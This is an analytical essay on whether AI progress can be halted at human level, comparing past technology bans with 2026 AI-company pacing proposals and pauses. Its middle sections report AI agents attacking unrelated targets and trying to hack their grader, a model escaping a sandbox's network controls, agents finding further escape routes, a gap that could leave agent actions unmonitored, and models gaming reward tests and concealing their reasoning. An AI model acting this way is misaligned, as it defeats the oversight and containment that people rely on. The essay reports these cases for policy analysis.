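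Almost thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born. Many countries forbid human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in a non-binding declaration. Grace finds the case striking because countries arrived at similar rules without explicitly coordinating, even though, in her view, cloning and genetic modification could have made them more competitive.

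The clearest breach of these norms involved germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's DNA. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

One researcher with modest resources had broken the rule, and other countries did not rush to follow because they had no reason to. A clinic in London lost nothing when two gene-edited children were born in China, and any advantage from editing would take a generation to appear. But if one company released an AI that was superhuman across fields, its competitors could start losing customers within weeks.

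Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and it discusses cloning as an apparent counterexample. Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate work, holds that bans "only delay the inevitable". No amount of restraint could refute this, because the company can always say that the delay is not over yet. A forecast for the next few decades does not need to settle whether a ban would hold forever, since a thirty-year delay would count as stopping over that period.

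### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile them, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its programme through a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

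The convention had no inspectors, and inspection would have been hard anyway, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Joy's general rule was that checking a ban is as hard as telling forbidden work from permitted work. He thought checking would have been simpler in 1945, since atomic tests are conspicuous and instruments can measure radioactivity. He expected technologies with a large commercial market to be harder to check than anything before them.

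Joy's "shining example" is therefore only a partial success. The United States has kept to its decision for more than fifty years, but its main rival cheated for about two decades. American restraint lasted partly because the country lost so little by it. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that releases them. A government that gave up superhuman AI while a rival secretly built it could lose far more, if the rival could control it.

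### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Nuclear power is the best test of restraint against an established business, because several countries turned against it even though the technology worked and companies were selling it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance from 1964, when opponents defeated a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Germany decided to shut down its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and closed the last one in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that such countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion in value and 1,000 to 10,000 lives each year.

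Safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a nuclear reactor about tenfold without ever banning reactors, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Like most technologies, nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants built, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost then discouraged further orders. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because the public blames them for an accident but gives them hardly any credit for approving a plant that runs well.

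None of this stopped nuclear power worldwide. France kept building reactors while Italy gave them up, and the main harm to Italy was more expensive electricity. AI Impacts also acknowledges serious doubt about how tempted electricity companies were by nuclear power, because much of its benefit is cleaner air, which they can't sell. AI developers can charge for most of what their systems do, and they see the money sooner. A reader's comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, which makes it harder to persuade policymakers to adopt strict rules.

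Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by scattering reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, involves much larger sums. AI Impacts puts the potential benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. The idea dates from 1974, but climate scientists treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with them in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Small campaign groups have since blocked outdoor experiments, and no government has deployed the technology.

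A norm within one small profession thus held for three decades despite an enormous potential gain, and one respected person was able to break it. Here too, holding back gave nobody else an advantage, because any country that cooled the planet would cool it for everyone.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Profit for the builder | Who could build it | Detecting a breach | What a rival gains from a breach |
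|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at first, later very large | Dozens of laboratories, mostly with public money | Fairly easy once researchers publish | Credit for a discovery |
| Cloned or edited children | Small | Many genetics laboratories and fertility clinics | Hard before a birth, easier after it | Almost nothing |
| Biological weapons | None on the open market | Dozens of states | Very hard | A weapon of doubtful use |
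| Nuclear power | Moderate, with much of the benefit going to the public | Governments and large companies | Easy | Cheaper electricity |
| Solar geoengineering | Small, because everyone shares the benefit | Any large country | Easy at full scale | Almost nothing |
| AI beyond human level | Very large | A handful of companies, with others months behind | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Customers, military strength and perhaps a lasting lead |

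AI looks easier to restrain than some of these cases in one respect, because far fewer organisations can train a leading model than can edit an embryo. It falls in the middle on ease of detection. AI Impacts notes that a half-built reactor is unmistakable, while a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

AI differs most from past cases of lasting restraint in how much profit it offers and how much a rival could gain by going ahead. In those cases, the people who held back lost little when somebody else did not. That is the main reason to doubt that AI developers will follow their example. The only way around this problem is the self-interest argument, which holds that building an AI nobody could control is like eating sand, because it would harm whoever did it. Developers and governments would have to accept that argument before anyone had built such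 a system and found out whether it was right.

A ban on AI would also have to work better than the earlier bans did. Two nuclear reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents half of them from being built removes about half the danger. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. The forecast that developers will stop or be stopped would likewise be wrong if even one of them went past human level.

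Restraint seems to have been easier in the past when a technology took a long time to build and earned no money along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, according to Maas, who wrote before ChatGPT made AI a household subject. Maas judged all of these conditions weak or absent for AI, but public opposition has since grown. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans said in a poll that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The other conditions remain unfavourable, because AI earns money at every stage and several companies in more than one country are building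 it.

### A lasting stop or a delay

Human cloning is the strongest evidence that a stop can last, though this one has lasted less than thirty years so far. Biological weapons also provide evidence, but only from the side that sincerely gave them up. Nuclear power shows that some countries can give up a profitable technology while others keep it. The pause on gene splicing lasted months and was followed by rules. The geoengineering taboo delayed research for about thirty years, and it is still unknown whether it has prevented deployment or only postponed it.

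Even advocates of restraint mostly ask for a delay. The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting its prohibition, and Aguirre allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Grace expects human-level AI to come eventually and thinks huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, though she adds that regulation and public distaste often slow things for much longer.

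Both sides can choose misleading examples. People who collect examples of restraint tend to include technologies that few people wanted. Grace herself wonders whether biological and chemical weapons are simply not useful. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but its batteries were also much worse than a tank of petrol. A list of technologies that nobody has built also leaves out those that were eventually built, so it can't show how often restraint fails.

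Pessimists, by contrast, tend to overlook cases where restraint worked. As Maas observes, people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the ones that were never built. When a government abandons a promising project, people tend to conclude afterwards that it would never have worked, so they don't count the decision as restraint.

The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence for both sides. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear weapons work under international control. The plan failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1955. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one lesson researchers draw from this, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet most of the states that considered building a bomb never did,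 and only nine have one today. This is a good record for limiting the spread of a technology but a bad one for preventing the technology altogether, which is what keeping AI from passing human level would require.

Scientists paused gene splicing, shunned geoengineering and rejected human cloning before anyone had built a large industry on them. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo can still work for AI, because so many people have already invested their careers in it. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for how AI development could still be stopped. Local protests grew into national movements, accidents strengthened the opposition, and regulation then made each new plant slower and more expensive to build. Even so, countries that still wanted reactors kept building them.

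## The case for continuing more slowly, and what its supporters have done

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for rules that would slow their own work, though none wanted to end it. They call this approach "pacing", meaning that developers hold back at times so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies had used the word in an open letter in July. Because these leaders run the companies, their conduct is a direct test of their position.

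### What convinced Amodei

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long presented his company as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two recent developments had convinced him this approach was no longer enough.

One was the speed of AI progress, which had increased drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

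The other was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. OpenAI was testing a large group of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into targets unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei argued that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned group with greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

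Amodei had not always favoured slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei thinks that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) before AI reaches critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

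The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each company would embed outside evaluators, with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

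According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted to keep China from catching up during a slowdown by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In October it gave six staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, access on these terms. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November.

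The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. But Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have less access than employees, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Companies can also limit what the public learns. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful account of Amodei's plans.

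At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers based on five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks before it trains a powerful model or puts one to use internally.
2. Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. A powerful new model waits, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to build a more advanced one.
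5. A company meets set safety thresholds before it advances its models further.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls the full version, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised". The limit would impose a wait, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Without the wait, a company could set each new model to work on its successor on the day training finished. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four successive generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast research became. Chalmers's hundredfold increase over 49 generations would take at least twelve years with 90-day waits and eight with 60-day waits, and longer once training time is included. The rule would limit how fast AI could build better AI, but it would not set a level at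 which the process had to end.

It also lets people and older models continue the research during the wait. Someone would have to decide which models are powerful enough for the rule to apply. Otherwise, a company could advance in steps just small enough to avoid it.

### Why Amodei rejects a stop

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

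The first reason is Vinge's argument about who gets there first, and it would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too. The other two would still apply, because they are reasons to build powerful AI even without rivals. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. A forecast of what Anthropic would do depends on his answer. If only rivalry keeps the company going, a reliable agreement could stop it, but if the hoped-for benefits also motivate it, it would want to continue anyway.

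The company's earlier statements leave this unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic advocated a pause, provided that several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Five months later, Amodei described a pause as both undesirable and infeasible.

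Amodei's case for staying in the race rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a good safety practice attracts staff and customers who care about it, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Embedded evaluators are a fair example, since OpenAI promised to admit them soon after Anthropic did. But he admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

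Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This resembles Grace's argument that accurate information about the danger would be enough to restrain a self-interested builder. The promise works only if Anthropic changes its mind in time, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. Anthropic would also be making this judgement itself, even though it stood to lose its main business by stopping.

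### Altman and Brockman's rising limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, by Altman and Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

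They also propose a series of capability thresholds that a developer could go beyond only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

Unlike Amodei's speed limit, this proposal addresses how capable AI should ultimately become, but it sets the limit above human level. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, and they ask society how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A developer could follow their proposal fully and still go well past human level.

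The thresholds could still prove stricter than they look. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continued and the test were applied honestly, no developer could pass the first threshold, and the temporary limit would become lasting. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the proposal has no force until other companies or a government adopt it, and they accept that interpreting any standard will require some judgement.

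### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI began holding back work before either proposal appeared. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it was delaying Astra, then its latest unreleased model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release the model.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved. Altman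 wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

The Astra delay lasted about a month. Fortune (2026) reported that by 8 September OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

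OpenAI paused training more broadly after a research model escaped containment on 20 September. The model was training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone had to stop the run by hand two and a half hours later.

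OpenAI abandoned that run. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further simulated attacks on its own system. During these tests, its agents found more ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed them.

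The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Those 11 days start on the day of the escape, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards, so that pause lasted at most 11 days.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause set OpenAI back against its competitors, though they didn't say by how much. It was a serious step because it applied to the company's strongest models and to nearly everything it did with them. Its purpose was to fix a fault, and OpenAI resumed work once it was satisfied with the fix.

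### Anthropic's delays, and the other companies

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article noted that both companies were slowing some work or releases but neither was stopping.

By the end of November Anthropic had taken several more steps. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve future AI, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time.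 Safety work is exempt. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 still to follow.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a matter of conscience. But about a month before the essay, the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus and explained it as a step to protect the model from theft. It therefore didn't invent the security explanation for the essay, though it may have had other reasons too. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

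He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed perhaps 80% of the gain to AI doing AI research. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, but even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would, at double speed, make as much progress in the rest of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

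Anthropic's 14-day rule is also much weaker than the law Amodei wants, which would require a wait four to six times as long. In Chalmers's example, a 14-day wait would allow the hundredfold increase in less than two years. One plausible reason for the difference is that a legal wait would also bind every American rival, while the voluntary one puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage.

Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, but Anthropic restricted Mythos to organisations it had vetted. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC.

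Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, despite Hassabis's endorsement. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the September call and said companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Musk supported the call, but the pauses and delays that companies announced in these months came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for most of the restraint on record among the leading developers.

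### Promises to pause

Both companies had made written promises long before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and it committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's reasoning started from the case of a single developer that pauses to put safety measures in place. In June it made a pause conditional on several developers stopping together, which follows the same reasoning.

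OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's later change, this weakened the document by making the company's caution depend partly on what others did. But the framework still committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, to give it time to work out further safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had reached this level, and that in August OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time.

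OpenAI therefore kept its promise. But the promise was to find safeguards before continuing, and the company began releasing the model about a month after announcing the delay. Nine months after dropping its own written promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining, which shows that a company can also hold back without one. Such a delay is easier to reverse because ending it breaks no public commitment.

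Both changes support the premise that rivals gain on any developer that stops. Anthropic began with an unconditional promise and withdrew it before having to keep it. If even a company founded on concern about safety won't commit to pausing alone, other developers are unlikely to make unconditional promises.

### Stronger models inside the companies

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies have models far more capable than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions described a widening gap between what the strongest systems can do and what people can control.

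Many employees doubted that the companies could ever release these models safely. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted training to stop altogether, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of their worries: that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on the tests that earn its rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes by giving explanations meant to satisfy the people watching them.

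Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the basic account. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. There is also public evidence of the stronger models, since Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

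The report matters because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. The model can work on mathematics and the company's own software, and it can help design the next model, which is the use most likely to carry AI further past human level. A developer could stop releasing products and still build superintelligence. Customers and outside researchers would then have no direct way to know how capable its models were, which is one reason Amodei wants risk assessments before internal use and evaluators on site.

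Developers have also tended to withhold models only temporarily. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

### What the companies have limited

A developer can limit how fast it trains models, which models it releases, or how capable it ever lets its models become. News reports often describe all three as slowing down, but only the third would keep AI at or near human level.

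| Step, all in 2026 | What it limited | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview (April) | Release | About two months, until a public model of the same class |
| OpenAI delays Astra (August) | Release and some development | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | Pace of training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (August) | Pace of training | Until smaller runs give more evidence of alignment |
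| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models (September) | Pace of training and internal use | At most 11 days |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining (November) | Pace of training | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic makes new models wait before they help with AI research (November) | Pace of AI-assisted research | 14 days for each model |
| Anthropic suspends general release of new frontier models (November) | Release | Until it detects misuse better |

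None of these steps limits how capable AI can eventually become. Each ends on a set date, or when the company is satisfied with its own safeguards. The September pause came closest to a complete halt, but OpenAI still planned to train a replacement for the model that had escaped.

The proposals go further than the steps their supporters have taken. Amodei's fifth principle and the thresholds of Altman and Brockman would both forbid a company to continue until it had met a standard of safety. If no company could meet that standard, pacing would turn into stopping, though nobody had chosen to stop. Whether that happened would depend on who set the standard and how firmly they applied it. As long as each company judges its own safeguards, it has a strong reason to find them sufficient.

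### Too weak, or too convenient

Many critics want a limit on how capable AI ultimately becomes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake and not just slow down, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, said the proposed waiting periods are too short. He thinks they would let the industry come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

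Amodei answers that a stop is impossible while authoritarian states would carry on, and that even an extra year or two would be valuable. This is a reasonable defence of pacing, but he accepts the critics' forecast that AI would keep becoming more capable under his plan. He and the critics disagree about whether researchers could make it safe in the time available.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody yet knows how to test reliably for what a model might do in future, so officials who approve models one at a time would sometimes approve a dangerous one, and companies would continue "with a stamp of approval". Embedded evaluators can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring works, but they don't have a reliable test either.

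Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are more doubtful about the danger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that governments define in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that point would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Anthropic has done a small, voluntary version of this by moving staff to alignment and security. But Fist, Khan and their colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly.

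Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite charge, that the plan suits Anthropic too well. He argues that regulation suited to firms with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. He also complains that Amodei, who says much about aligning AI, doesn't address how to align the officials who would hold power over it.

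Parts of the proposal fit this theory badly. The proposal applies to frontier developers, so a small company would face its costs only on reaching the frontier. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obeyed the rules. A firm writing a law to suit itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But a company near the frontier does gain something if the law makes its closest rivals wait as well.

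Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but points out that the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since said he intends to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

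## Whether human level is a point at which anyone could stop

Anyone who wanted AI to stay at human level would have to notice when it got there and act before it went further. Noticing is hard because AI's abilities grow at different rates, so a system may never be at human level in everything at once. It is also hard to act in time, because AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, which leaves people less time to decide.

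### Four skills at different speeds

Suppose a developer scores its AI in four skills, on a scale where 100 is the level of a capable professional, and each score rises by a fixed number of points a year.

| Skill | Gain per year | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 | 110 | 155 | 200 | 290 |
| Programming | 30 | 80 | 110 | 140 | 200 |
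| Planning research | 20 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Running a project with other people | 15 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 27.5 | 72.5 | 100 | 127.5 | 182.5 |

If this developer has promised to stop at human level, the point at which it should stop is unclear. Its AI already beats professionals at mathematics. The average score reaches 100 after one year, when the AI is still poor at running a project. All four skills reach 100 only after four years, and by then the mathematics score is 290. If the developer waited for the weakest skill to reach 100, it would keep its promise and still build an AI far better than professionals at mathematics and programming.

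The average also depends on which skills the developer chooses to count. Without mathematics, the average of the other three reaches 100 after about 22 months instead of 12.

Real scores are harder to interpret than these. Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but a gain of ten points on an AI test may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other. A developer couldn't safely infer from a score of 90 that its AI was nearly at human level, or from a score of 290 how far past human level it was.

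The developer could, to some extent, leave mathematics alone and train only the weak skills, because reinforcement learning can target particular kinds of work. But it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is less useful where nobody can define success clearly or check it quickly, as when a researcher decides what to study next. This is often why the weak skills are weak. Pretraining is less selective and tends to raise many abilities together.

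AI models' abilities are also uneven within AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding tasks, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

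AI could thus take over most of the work of improving AI while still failing at many ordinary jobs. A government that waited to intervene until AI could do those jobs might miss its best chance.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A single number would be easier to track than a long list of skills. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

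Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model goes through a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 on four successive predictions. The product of these is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is about 1.39.

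OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics, including solutions to famous open problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose by only ten percentage points, from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

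Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity should remain informative after other tests have stopped being useful. It would also work no matter how much of the research AI was doing. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out. The rising limits that Altman and Brockman proposed are based on this kind of measurement.

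However, no point on this scale marks human level. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers could use a perplexity limit to decide where to stop, but they would not know which abilities they would find beyond it.

### Kaplan's objections

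Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan used OpenAI's models to make the point. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

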